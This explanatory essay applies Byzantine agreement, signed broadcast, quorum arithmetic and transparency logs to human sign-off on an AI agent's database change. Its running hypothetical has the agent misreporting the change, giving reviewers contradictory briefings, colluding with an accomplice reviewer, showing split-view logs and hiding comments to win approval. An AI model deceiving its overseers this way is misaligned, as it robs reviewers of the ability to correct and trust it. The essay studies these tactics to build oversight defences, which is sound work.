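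*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents the problem of reaching agreement as a story. The Byzantine army surrounds a city, and a commanding general sends an order by messenger to his lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. Lamport later explained that he had learned from a well-known puzzle about dining philosophers that people notice a problem when it is presented as a story. The problem became well known, and engineers now call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different lies to different people.

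In the database example, the agent is the commander, the reviewers are the lieutenants, and the order is the agent's account of the change. Lamport and colleagues require two things of a solution:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order. Honest reviewers, in other words, all settle on the same account.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends. If the agent is honest, honest reviewers all settle on the account it gave.

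Either condition is easy to meet alone. Reviewers who ignore every briefing satisfy IC1, and reviewers who believe whatever the agent tells them satisfy IC2. After settling on an account, each reviewer still decides for herself whether to approve the change.

### Why two reviewers are not enough

In the first case, any one of the agent, the engineer and the administrator may be lying. They don't sign their messages, so each can misreport what another said.

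In the first case, the agent is honest and tells both reviewers "expires", but the administrator falsely tells the engineer that he heard "permanent". IC2 requires her to settle on "expires". In the second case, the agent lies, telling her "expires" and him "permanent", and he truthfully reports what he heard. The engineer receives the same two messages as before, so she must again settle on "expires". But for all the administrator knows, the agent honestly told both reviewers "permanent" and the engineer is lying, so he must settle on "permanent". The two honest reviewers have settled on different accounts, which violates IC1.

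Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They had already published a rigorous proof of this result in 1980.

The difficulty comes from not knowing who might lie. If the engineer and the administrator knew that only the agent might lie, they would just compare briefings, accept the account if the briefings matched, and reject both if they didn't.

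### How three reviewers do it

A third reviewer, say the privacy lawyer, makes it possible to cope with one unknown liar. The procedure is called OM(1), for "oral messages" with at most one traitor:

1. The agent sends its account to each reviewer.
2. Each reviewer tells the other two what she received.
3. Each reviewer now has three reports, one from the agent and two from colleagues. She settles on the account that appears at least twice. If there isn't one, she uses a default that everyone chose beforehand, which here is to treat the change as unexplained and refuse it.

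| Who lies | Honest reviewer | Heard from the agent | Heard from colleagues | Settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Engineer | expires | administrator: expires; lawyer: permanent | expires |
| Lawyer | Administrator | expires | engineer: expires; lawyer: permanent | expires |
| Agent | Engineer | expires | administrator: permanent; lawyer: nothing | default |
| Agent | Administrator | permanent | engineer: expires; lawyer: nothing | default |
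| Agent | Lawyer | nothing | engineer: expires; administrator: permanent | default |

If the lawyer lies, the engineer and the administrator each have the agent's true account twice and outvote her. If the agent lies, all three reviewers are honest and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same result.

The procedure does not always reveal who lied. If the agent tells the engineer and the administrator "expires" and tells the lawyer "permanent", all three settle on "expires". The engineer can't tell whether the agent lied to the lawyer or the lawyer lied about what the agent said. A company deciding whether to trust its agent should probably care more about the lawyer's conflicting report than about the result of the vote.

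For rare and dangerous changes, a cruder rule may be good enough. Each reviewer settles on her account only if every colleague reports an identical one, and otherwise refuses the change. Two honest reviewers can then never settle on different accounts, however many others lie, because each would have needed a matching report from the other. But any one reviewer can block an honest agent's change by misreporting her briefing, whereas blocking a change under a three-of-five rule normally takes three people. The more elaborate procedures are for companies that can't accept giving each reviewer that veto.

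### Larger panels

With unsigned messages, coping with m liars takes at least 3m + 1 parties, counting the intermediary. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the three-party case. Suppose six parties had a procedure for coping with two liars. Three people could run it by playing two parts each. A single liar among them would control only two of the six parts, so the procedure would still work. But three people can't cope with one liar, so the six-party procedure can't exist. The same argument rules out any group of 3m or fewer.

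Lamport and colleagues show that the bound stays the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. It also applies to reviewers who only have to agree roughly on when a permission expires.

The bound assumes that any m of the parties might lie, but a company may know more than that. *Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025) and *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) give a more general condition, based on a list of every set of parties that might lie together. Agreement with unsigned messages is possible as long as no three of those sets combined include everyone. For sign-off, this gives the following minimum panels.

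| Who may lie | Reviewers needed without signatures |
|---|---|
| Only the agent, and everyone knows it | 2 |
| Any one party | 3 |
| The agent and one reviewer | 4 |
| Any two parties | 6 |

Five reviewers can therefore cope with an agent that has one accomplice among them. They fail if any two of the six parties might be lying, because two dishonest reviewers could then be falsely accusing an honest agent, and the honest reviewers can't reliably tell that apart from an agent with an accomplice.

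If the agent has an accomplice on the panel, the reviewers need more than one round of comparing notes. The lecture notes *The Dolev-Strong Protocol* (Roughgarden, 2021) show why with a counterexample that fits this panel exactly. The agent tells the engineer and the lawyer "expires" and tells the administrator and the product manager "permanent". Its accomplice, the operations engineer, tells the engineer and the lawyer that he heard "expires", and tells the administrator and the product manager that he heard "permanent". The engineer and the lawyer each count three reports of "expires" and two of "permanent", while the administrator and the product manager count the reverse, so the four honest reviewers still disagree after comparing notes.

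The remedy is a longer procedure, OM(2), in which reviewers also tell one another what each colleague told them. The four honest reviewers discover that the operations engineer said "expires" to two of them and "permanent" to the other two, so all four replace his report with the default. With two reports of "expires", two of "permanent" and one default, no account has a majority, and all four refuse the change. This takes 85 messages, compared with 25 for the single round. Computers can easily send that many, but five busy people would probably not do so for every database change.

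### What signatures change

Signatures remove most of the difficulty. In the three-party argument, the administrator could invent a briefing and attribute it to the agent. If the agent signs every briefing, the administrator can't do this, and two conflicting signed briefings prove that the agent told the reviewers different things. Two reviewers are then enough to cope with one unknown liar.

Lamport and colleagues also give a signed procedure, SM(m), that copes with m liars in a group of any size:

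1. The agent signs its account and sends it to every reviewer.
2. A reviewer who receives a properly signed account that is new to her adds it to her list. She adds her own signature and forwards it to every reviewer who hasn't yet signed it.
3. Forwarding stops once accounts have had time to collect m + 1 signatures, including the agent's. A reviewer whose list has exactly one account settles on it. If the list has none or several, she uses the default.

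Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that f + 1 rounds of messages are enough to reach agreement despite f liars, and that fewer are never enough, provided at least two parties are honest. The agent's briefing counts as the first round.

Without a third round, the agent and its accomplice, the operations engineer, could lead honest reviewers to different decisions. The agent sends all five reviewers a signed "expires" and secretly sends the operations engineer a signed "permanent" as well. In the second round, the operations engineer forwards "permanent" to the administrator alone. If the exchange stops there, the administrator has two accounts and refuses, while the other engineer, the lawyer and the manager have only "expires" and accept it. A third round gives the administrator time to forward "permanent" to the others. The liars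 can't wait until round three to send a conflicting account to just one reviewer, because an account that arrives then must carry three signatures. At most two belong to liars, so an honest reviewer signed it earlier and has already sent it to everybody.

Dolev and Strong's lower limit applies whatever the messages contain, even if the faulty parties only fail to pass messages on. Their procedure uses fewer messages than SM(m). Two conflicting signed accounts are enough to prove that the agent is faulty, so no reviewer needs to forward more than two. On a panel of five, each reviewer sends at most two accounts to the other four, for a maximum of 40 forwarded messages.

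All this assumes that everyone starts with the correct public keys and that messages arrive on time. Roughgarden writes that the timing assumption "should bother us a lot", since real networks suffer outages and attacks. Human reviewers respond more slowly and less predictably than networks. A round might last a day, and a reviewer who can't reply that day counts as faulty, even if they were only travelling.

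The agent's signature should also cover the proposal's identity. Otherwise a dishonest reviewer could present what the agent signed about last week's change as a statement about today's. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers for this reason. Overlapping reviews are especially risky. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that no signed protocol with a single shared set-up can stay secure if a third or more of the parties are dishonest and even two runs overlap. A company with several changes under review at once should therefore give each one its own number, which the agent must not choose.

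### Reaching each other without the agent

Every procedure so far needs reviewers to reach one another by a route the agent doesn't control. A company could easily break this condition without noticing. Reviewers often discuss a change in the comments on a ticket, and the agent may manage the tickets, summarise the thread for latecomers or relay questions. An agent that carries every unsigned message can falsely tell the engineer and the administrator that their briefings matched. Lamport and colleagues point out that nothing can guarantee IC1 for two lieutenants who can communicate only through traitors.

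If the reviewers sign their own messages, the agent can no longer alter them, but it can still fail to deliver them. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed agreement works as long as the honest parties form a connected network, meaning that any two can reach each other through honest parties alone. Their unsigned procedure is more demanding, since with the minimum number of parties it needs a direct line between every pair.

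The cruder rule from earlier holds up better than the full procedures. If honest reviewers each refuse to sign off until they have a signed, matching report from every colleague, no two of them will settle on different accounts, even if the agent carries all their messages. Losing messages can only make reviewers refuse. But if the agent also handed out the public keys, it can sign as anyone, and the rule no longer protects the reviewers.

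Reviewers can come away with different accounts even when they all read one briefing on a shared page. Lamport and colleagues noted a similar problem in computers. Even if every processor reads the same wire, a faulty device can send a marginal signal, which some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1. Similarly, a briefing that says "Access lapses when no longer required" may sound temporary to the engineer and permanent to the administrator. Reviewers can also get different accounts from an honest source if they consult it while it is changing, as when the agent corrects the page between two reviewers' visits.

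Agreement requires fewer honest parties when everyone receives the same message. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, trace the usual requirement of more than 3f parties, where f is the number of faulty ones, to the faulty parties' ability to equivocate, or send different messages to different parties. If a channel delivers every message identically to everyone, more than 2f parties are enough.

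### When messages have no deadline

The signed procedures run in rounds, and rounds need deadlines. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, so nobody can distinguish a slow colleague from one who has gone silent for good. Designers of such systems often aim for something weaker than full agreement. Aguilera, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Frugal Byzantine Computing*, define two versions:

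- **Consistent broadcast:** If the sender is honest, every honest party eventually accepts its message. No two honest parties ever accept different messages from the sender.
- **Reliable broadcast:** The same conditions hold, and if any honest party accepts a message, every honest party eventually does.

If the sender is dishonest, both consistent and reliable broadcast may leave every reviewer waiting forever. Consistent broadcast also allows the sender to leave out only some of them. The agent could brief the three reviewers most likely to approve and send nothing to the security engineer, which satisfies the definition because those three have the same account. Reliable broadcast would eventually get the briefing to the engineer, but if three approvals are enough, the action may go ahead before she receives it.

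Reliable broadcast doesn't need signatures. Take the agent and the five reviewers, and assume that at most one of the six lies. A procedure published by Gabriel Bracha in 1984, which Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, set out, then works like this:

1. The agent sends its text to everyone, and everyone repeats to everyone what they received.
2. A party that hears the same text from four parties announces that it is "ready" to accept that text. A party that hears "ready" from two parties announces "ready" too.
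3. A party that collects five "ready" announcements for a text accepts it.

Two different texts can't each get four repetitions, because at least two of the six parties would have to repeat both, and only one party lies. If one honest reviewer collects five announcements, at least four came from honest parties, who sent them to everyone. Every honest party therefore hears at least two announcements, which prompts it to make its own, and all honest parties eventually collect five.

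Reaching agreement generally takes 3f + 1 parties if f of them may lie. Some engineers believed they could reduce that number by attaching a small piece of trusted hardware to each machine to stop it from telling different parties different things. In 2012, Clement and colleagues showed that neither this hardware nor the use of signatures is enough on its own.

Their arguments are easiest to follow with three parties, the agent, the administrator and the engineer, one of whom may be faulty. Suppose the agent can't equivocate, but nobody can prove what it sent. It tells both reviewers "expires", but its message to the engineer is delayed. The administrator falsely tells her that it said "permanent". For all she knows, he is honest and has accepted "permanent", and the agent has since crashed. In that case reliable broadcast would require her to accept "permanent" too, so she accepts it, even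 though the agent sent "expires".

Now suppose the agent signs everything but equivocates, sending the two reviewers conflicting accounts, and this time messages between the reviewers are slow. Neither reviewer can wait forever for a colleague who may have gone silent, so each accepts the account they received. By the time they see both signed accounts, which together prove that the agent lied, they have already accepted.

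With both protections, 2f + 1 parties are enough to tolerate f liars. That reduces the minimum from four parties to three for one liar, and from seven to five for two. Clement and colleagues prove this by converting any procedure that tolerates crashes into one that tolerates lies. They say the conversion is impractical because each receiver has to replay almost the entire history of the system.

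A signed briefing protects the engineer only if she waits to see her colleagues' copies before she approves. Otherwise, like a log, it is only evidence for a later investigation.

### Counting only approvals that match

The gate can do some of the comparing itself. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which each reviewer, usually an AI model, signs a judgement that includes the fingerprint of the proposed change and an identifier for the package of evidence and policy behind it. The gate counts approvals together only if both match. In the database example, it would no longer count an approval based on "expires" together with one based on "permanent". To get three approvals, the agent would have to find three reviewers willing to approve based on the same account.

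Honestly tailored briefings would fail this test too, since the lawyer's and the administrator's are meant to differ. One solution is for the agent to put all five briefings in a single bundle, mark which part is for whom and have every approval carry the fingerprint of the whole bundle. The engineer can then read just her own part or also check what the agent told the others. If reviewers read all the parts, the agent is back to sending everyone the same message, which reduced its success rate from 80% to 60% in the earlier example.

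Matching fingerprints don't stop two conflicting versions of a change from each collecting enough approvals. Suppose the engineer and the lawyer approve the version that expires, the administrator and the manager approve the permanent one, and the dishonest operations engineer approves both. Each version has three approvals, which is a valid quorum under a three-of-five rule.

A little counting shows what threshold prevents this. Two quorums of size q have 2q places between them, but there are only n reviewers to fill those places, so at least 2q − n reviewers must belong to both. (The agent doesn't vote, so n counts only reviewers here.) If the overlap is larger than the number f of dishonest reviewers, it includes an honest one, and an honest reviewer doesn't approve two conflicting versions. The condition is therefore

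2q − n > f.

For a panel of five:

| Approvals required | Smallest overlap | Dishonest reviewers it can withstand | Reviewers needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With one dishonest reviewer, three approvals are too few and four are enough.

The dishonest reviewers must also be unable to block everything by refusing to vote. Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter stated both requirements in general form, as *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) recounts: any two quorums must share an honest member, and some quorum must contain no dishonest members, whoever they are. With f dishonest reviewers, the second requirement means that q can be at most n − f. Together with the overlap condition, this gives n > 3f, the same bound as for the generals. With five reviewers, only a threshold of four meets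 both requirements if one reviewer is dishonest, and no threshold does if two are.

A company with a single honest gate doesn't need the overlap. If every approval for change number 412 goes to one gate, and the gate executes one version and then closes the number, three approvals out of five are enough to keep two versions from both taking effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a design of this general kind for AI agents that change infrastructure. A control plane, the software that coordinates the system, sends the proposal and its evidence to a panel of validators, and one gate admits the change based on their signed votes.

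The overlap matters again if several machines count approvals separately, such as when the company keeps copies of its database in two regions and each has its own gate. It also matters if approvals unlock a signing key, as in Shamir's scheme, and any server will execute a command signed with that key. Even where one gate is enough, it has to be trustworthy, so the agent must not be able to modify it. A single gate also executes whichever version gets three approvals first, even if the other version is better, and one of those approvals may come from the dishonest reviewer.

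### Agreement on a false account

None of these procedures tests whether the agent's account is true. Lamport and colleagues noted the same limit in computers, where a solution to the generals' problem can only ensure that every processor uses the same reading from a faulty sensor, and that reading may be meaningless. For important inputs, they recommend several separate sensors and an agreement procedure that gives all processors the same set of readings.

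He and Yu prove the corresponding result for approvals. Their main example resembles the database change: an operator proposes to give a read-only account write access in production. Every validator receives the same request and evidence, follows the protocol and signs once. A quorum approves the change, which breaks a rule that keeps parts of the system separate. No validator was dishonest, so neither signatures nor a larger overlap between quorums would have helped.

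No rule for counting approvals can, by itself, stop a dangerous change when every reviewer has received the same false account. The same votes, signatures and fingerprints could occur whether the change is safe or dangerous, so a gate that checks only these must treat both cases alike. The gate also needs something from outside the vote, such as an automatic check of the change itself, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a known limit on how often reviewers wrongly approve. Suppose the agent sends all five reviewers the same signed statement that the reporting program can only read records. The fingerprints match, and there is no equivocation to detect because the agent told every reviewer the same thing. If at least four reviewers approve, a four-of-five gate will open even if the file also lets the program delete every record.

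## Detecting that different reviewers were told different things

Byzantine agreement stops honest reviewers from settling on different accounts, but requires them to exchange several rounds of messages before anyone can decide. Another approach lets the agent tell each reviewer anything, but ensures that any inconsistency leaves proof. A reviewer's computer can look for much of that proof in a fraction of a second.

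Most of the tools come from web security. A browser trusts that it has reached a bank's website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate linking the bank's name to a public key. A dishonest or hacked authority can sign a certificate for an impostor. This happened in 2011 at the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, counts the incident among the main motives for inventing Certificate Transparency. Under that system, authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where the bank can notice one it never requested.

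### A log of four briefings

An append-only log is a list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Suppose the company puts the agent's briefings into such a log. So far it holds four, for the security engineer, the database administrator, the privacy lawyer and the product manager. The operator combines them into a Merkle tree, a tree of fingerprints:

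1. It computes the fingerprint of each briefing. Call these a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and computes the fingerprint of the pair, L. It does the same with c and d to get R.
3. It joins L to R and computes one last fingerprint, the root. These 64 characters depend on every letter of all four briefings.
4. It signs a short statement of the number of entries, four, and the root. This statement is a *checkpoint*.

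The lawyer can check that the log contains her briefing without seeing anyone else's. The operator sends her d and L, which together form an *inclusion proof*. She computes c from her copy, joins it to d to get R, joins L to R, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. The two match only if the log holds exactly the text she received. The proof contains two fingerprints for a log of four entries and only twenty for a log of a million.

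A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the administrator kept the checkpoint from when the log had two entries and its root was L. The operator sends him R, and he checks that L and R together produce the new root. If the operator had meanwhile rewritten the engineer's briefing, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to L, and the operator couldn't find any R that made the proof work.

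### Two logs for two readers

These checks are not enough if the operator keeps two logs. Suppose the agent runs the log and shows each reviewer a different version, which is called a *split view*. In the engineer's version, every briefing says that the new permission expires, while in the administrator's, every briefing says that it is permanent. Each version contains its reader's own briefing exactly as delivered and grows only by adding entries, so all the inclusion and consistency proofs succeed. Neither reviewer will find anything wrong, however often they check their own copy.

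The reviewers will find the discrepancy as soon as they compare checkpoints. Both checkpoints cover four entries and carry the agent's signature, but their roots differ. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, so the signed pair is proof of misconduct. If the two logs have different lengths, the reviewers also need a consistency proof or a copy of the entries. An operator that supplies neither may just be offline.

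Comparing checkpoints works even if the agent honestly tailors each briefing, because everyone's checkpoint should be the same even though their briefings differ. But matching checkpoints don't rule out equivocation. The agent could put "expires" in the engineer's briefing and "permanent" in the administrator's, and record both in a single honest log. All five reviewers can read that log, but one of them has to read it to find the contradiction. An agent that equivocates must therefore either leave the contradiction where reviewers can read it or keep two logs, which they can detect by comparing checkpoints.

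### Once separated, always separated

Having readers sign what they have seen makes two logs hard to maintain. Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, called the resulting guarantee fork consistency. Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, built a file system on it. They were concerned with software projects that keep their code on somebody else's server. In 2003 an intruder took over the main servers of Debian, a free operating system, and its administrators froze development for days while they looked for damage.

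In the simplest version of their design, each user signs every operation along with the complete history before it. Suppose the reviewers discuss the database change on a page that the agent runs. The administrator writes that the permission is permanent, and the agent hides his comment from the engineer. She then adds her own comment and signs a history that lacks his. Neither history now extends the other, and each reviewer's software accepts only histories that extend the one that reviewer last signed. From then on, the agent can't show either of them anything the other writes without revealing the fork.

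Li and colleagues describe this as the strongest guarantee possible without a trusted party online. If the engineer doesn't know whether the administrator has commented, she can't tell his silence from a hidden comment. The guarantee may also be weak protection in a sign-off. The agent has to keep the two reviewers apart for good to avoid detection, but it may need to avoid detection only until the action is approved, perhaps for one afternoon.

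Li and colleagues suggest limiting how long a fork can last by having a small trusted machine update one file every five seconds. Two users who both see its latest update know that the server can't have separated them for longer than that. The gate in the database example could play a similar role, since every approval has to reach it. If each approval includes the history that the reviewer saw, the gate can reject approvals whose histories conflict. But the agent could still show one history to three reviewers and another to the remaining two, and the gate would detect no conflict if it received approvals only from the first three. To prevent this, the gate would need all five reviewers to confirm which history they saw, even though only three have to approve, so one absent reviewer would hold up every change.

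### Passing checkpoints around

Readers can also send each other the checkpoints they receive, which engineers call gossip. Researchers have proposed gossip protocols for web certificates, but according to *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026), nobody has standardised or deployed them. Certificate Transparency therefore still has no mechanism for checking that a log's operator shows everyone the same log. Browsers compensate by requiring a certificate to appear in more than one log, typically two, but the certificate authority chooses the logs and may itself be dishonest. Dahlberg lists split views among the incidents that have occurred in certificate logs.

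Gossip may work better among people who already message each other. In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) attach checkpoint data to a fraction of ordinary messages in an encrypted messaging app, adding 119 bytes to each one. In a simulation with 12,000 users, 20% took part and attached the data to about 5% of their messages, and a split view aimed at particular users produced evidence within about five minutes. The app encrypts the data along with the message, so the company carrying the messages can't pick out the ones that contain evidence. It would have to block every message between the two groups shown different views to sustain the split.

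Five reviewers send far fewer messages than 12,000 users, so we can infer little about them from the five-minute figure. The design should still suit them, since their email or chat program could add the latest checkpoint to every message they send each other about the change. The agent may carry those messages as long as it can't read them, but many companies want their agent to summarise the discussion, which requires reading them. Pagnin's *Split-View protection in centralised transparency logs* offers a technique for the case where all communication runs through the log. The technique is provably secure if up to a third of active users are corrupt, or one reviewer on a panel of five.

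If a user's view in MINGLE is false from the moment she registers, she has no earlier honest checkpoint to contradict it, so the split will go unnoticed until a message crosses between the groups. A newly appointed reviewer is in this position, and so is every reviewer if the company starts a new log for each change.

### Witnesses

A *witness* is an outside party that remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature, a cosignature, only if the new log extends the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets readers check that a checkpoint has enough cosignatures before they trust an inclusion proof based on it. A single cosignature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, not that no split view exists, according to a discussion at Sigsum (2022),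 an open-source log project.

Unlike gossip, witnesses can protect a reader who is cut off from all other readers. Dahlberg gives the example of the San Bernardino case of 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write special software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. A phone in an evidence room can't compare checkpoints with other phones. But if iPhones installed only software that appeared in a log with enough cosignatures, the proof would arrive with the software, and the phone could check it using only the witnesses' public keys, which it would already have. Apple could still have made the special version, but the phone would have installed it only if Apple had entered it in the log that everyone else reads.

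A security engineer approving changes from home at two in the morning, with the agent as her only source of information, is almost as isolated as that phone. If her briefing arrives with cosignatures, her own software can verify that it is in the same log her colleagues see. That software must be outside the agent's control, or the agent could display a green tick whether or not the check passed.

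She should require enough cosignatures to meet the same overlap condition that kept two conflicting versions from both being approved, 2q − n > f, where n is now the number of witnesses, q the number of required cosignatures and f the number of dishonest witnesses. Möller, writing on Sigsum's mailing list, gives an example with eight witnesses where readers accept any five cosignatures. If two witnesses are dishonest and will sign anything, the operator can show one version of the log to three of the honest witnesses and a second version to the other three. Each version then gets five cosignatures, so readers accept both. If only one witness is dishonest, the seven honest ones divide into four and three. The version shown to three gets only four cosignatures, so readers reject it.

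The condition gives the following results for eight witnesses.

| Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses needed to block the log by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |

Six is the best number of witnesses when any of them might help create a split view or block the log, because any two can misbehave without causing either problem. With five or seven, the log can withstand only one misbehaving witness. Möller also notes that a group needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one that misbehaves.

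In August 2026 the messaging app Signal introduced a log of its users' public keys, so that a compromised server can't quietly give someone an impostor's key. The security firm Trail of Bits (2026) runs one of the three auditors that act as the log's witnesses, and Cloudflare and Signal run the others. The app requires signatures from all three, so one honest auditor is enough to end a split view. To avoid false alarms when an auditor is briefly offline, the app accepts signatures up to seven days old. A malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for up to a week before users see warnings. That delay may be tolerable for conversations that last for years, but a database change takes effect moments after the third approval. Reviewers would need cosignatures on the exact checkpoint that covers their briefings.

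Cosignatures also don't guarantee that a reader has the newest checkpoint. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack that exploits this. In the database example, an internal auditor reads every log entry to look for contradictory briefings, but the agent keeps sending her yesterday's checkpoint, with its genuine cosignatures, while the reviewers accept today's. She never sees the new briefings, or sees them too late. Nobody has signed anything inconsistent, so the signatures provide no proof of the attack afterwards. One remedy is to put the time in each checkpoint and have witnesses verify it, so that the auditor can reject any checkpoint more than a few minutes old.

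### Counting independent witnesses

The quorum arithmetic assumes that one failure doesn't corrupt several witnesses at once. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (July 2026) reported a flaw in sigstore-go, a software library that checks whether downloaded programs carry valid signatures and appear in public logs. Users could require evidence from several logs, so that one compromised log wouldn't be enough to fool them. But the library counted log entries, or routes to a valid signature, without checking whether they came from different logs. One compromised log could therefore meet the requirement by forging several entries.

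OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists version 1.2.0 as the fix. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-49834*, the flaw didn't affect Cosign, a related tool, because Cosign requires only one log. Its users therefore had no such protection to lose. A sign-off gate has the same flaw if it counts keys instead of people.

Correct software can still count witnesses that aren't independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small witness devices in the hands of trusted custodians. TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network, and the article counts the team as the only "reputational unit" behind it. Fifteen cosignatures from these devices protect well against a stolen device, but much less well against a fault at TrustFabric. A similar concern applies to Signal's auditors, because Cloudflare now audits the key logs of both Signal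 and WhatsApp, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are*.

The public witness network isn't ready for important decisions yet. TrustFabric's page at Transparency.dev lists witnesses for development and staging (the last trial stage before real use), and TrustFabric says there that it is still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing and a staging witness, with a production one under construction. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users of "decent odds of encountering bugs".

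A company could meanwhile set up its own witnesses, since a witness only has to store a checkpoint, verify a short proof and sign. The legal department, the security team, an outside accountant and a business partner could each run one. Four is the minimum needed to tolerate one bad witness. They would not be independent if an agent had administrator rights over all four machines.

### Comparing before signing

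Witnesses that sign without consulting one another need a quorum of more than two-thirds if they are to tolerate both dishonest signatures and refusals. Kong and colleagues show that a smaller share is enough if the parties compare notes first. Their design for web certificates, CTng, relies on monitors, organisations that read the logs and look for suspicious certificates. It assumes at most f dishonest monitors out of at least 2f + 1, and works in periods:

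1. Each log operator sends every monitor its checkpoint for the period, with the new certificates.
2. A monitor forwards the first valid checkpoint it receives to the other monitors. It then waits long enough for any conflicting one to reach it.
3. If no conflict appears and the certificates match the checkpoint, the monitor signs.
4. Once f + 1 monitors have signed, their joint signature goes to browsers, which reject anything without it.

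If at most f monitors are faulty, any f + 1 signatures include at least one from an honest monitor. Two honest monitors never sign conflicting checkpoints, because each forwards its checkpoint to the other and waits for the other's before signing. If the operator sends out conflicting checkpoints, the monitors can publish both as proof. If the operator sends nothing, f + 1 monitors can jointly declare it faulty. In tests on modest hardware, the prototype supported 32 monitors with up to 8 of them faulty.

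The saving depends on messages between honest monitors arriving within a known time, which is a reasonable assumption for computers on a company network. Comparing checkpoints needs no human judgement, so the five reviewers' computers could run the procedure among themselves within seconds. Three signatures would then be enough even if two of the five computers were compromised, as long as the agent doesn't control the network between them.

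### What a sign-off log has to contain

At least one proposal would apply these methods to AI agents (Mih, 2026). Mih observes that companies often sign each record of what an agent did and then put the records in ordinary storage. The signatures show that nobody has altered the individual records, but not whether someone has deleted the inconvenient ones, so an outsider "cannot distinguish an honest archive from a curated one". Mih proposes a local log whose operator regularly sends signed checkpoints to an outside witness. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The witness is an essential check because, in the text published by the IETF (2026), the party that writes the records also runs the log.

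Sign-off needs a record of what the agent told people as well as what it did, because the deception is in what it told them. The log for the database change should contain every view as the reviewer received it, not as the agent intended to send it, along with the reviewer's name, the time, the change number and the fingerprint of the proposed file. If the engineer asks in a chat whether the permission expires, the log must also include the agent's answer, because it is part of her view.

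An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a text, but no proof can show that the agent told the engineer nothing else. The best available defence is for her review program to display only messages that arrive with an inclusion proof, and for company policy to require reviewers to ignore anything the agent sends by another route. A reviewer may still fail to ignore a helpful phone call from the agent because she doesn't think of it as a briefing.

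Confidentiality is a smaller problem than it seems, because witnesses see only checkpoints and consistency proofs. An outside firm can therefore serve as a witness without seeing any information about the company's customers. Signal's auditors examine the log in more detail, but Yen (2026) explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* that Signal cryptographically disguises user data before the auditors receive it.

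Yen notes that auditors can't tell whether the data in Signal's log is accurate. Signal leaves that check to users' phones, each of which has its own key and automatically looks for false entries under its owner's number. Sign-off has no equivalent check, because the engineer knows what her briefing said but not whether it was true, and she has no reason to look up the administrator's. The company therefore has to assign a person, or a program the agent doesn't control, to read all five briefings together and look for contradictions.

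### Before or after the gate opens

Web security is moving towards finishing checks before anyone relies on the result. Today a browser may accept a certificate based on log operators' promises to publish it soon. Under an IETF draft for Merkle Tree Certificates, the certificate itself contains the inclusion proof and the cosignatures. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) reports that Google plans to start using the system in 2027.

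A sign-off gate can follow the same order. It would wait until the log contained all five briefings and enough witnesses had cosigned a checkpoint covering them. It would then accept only approvals that name that checkpoint. These steps take seconds and need no human attention, so there is little reason to skip them, although a witness outage would delay urgent changes. Reading the briefings for contradictions takes longer, and a company might postpone it for changes that it can undo. The database change is only partly reversible, because an administrator can restore the old access rules in a minute but nobody can recall any customer records that an outsider copied in the meantime.

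Critics of detection can fairly object that proof is little use once the records are gone. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* makes a related point when it ties the value of logs to a "tight feedback loop" of detection and response. Supporters can reply that a party that expects exposure won't equivocate. The evidence also lasts, because an operator that hides entries from some users creates a permanent fork that is easy to detect, according to the IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026). Exposure is a serious threat to a certificate authority, whose business depends on trust. DigiNotar, for example, went bankrupt within weeks of the news of its break-in.

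A rough calculation shows how much the timing of the checks matters. Suppose a deceptive change gives its proposer a gain of G, exposure brings a penalty of L, and the checks expose 95% of deceptions. If the checks run after the gate opens, the deceiver keeps G even when exposed, so deterring deception requires 0.95L to be more than G, which means the penalty must be larger than the gain. If the checks run first, exposure also blocks the change, so 0.95L only has to be more than 0.05G, and a penalty of about a nineteenth of the gain is enough. Deterrence by later exposure is therefore weakest where the gain is largest, and those actions are often irreversible.

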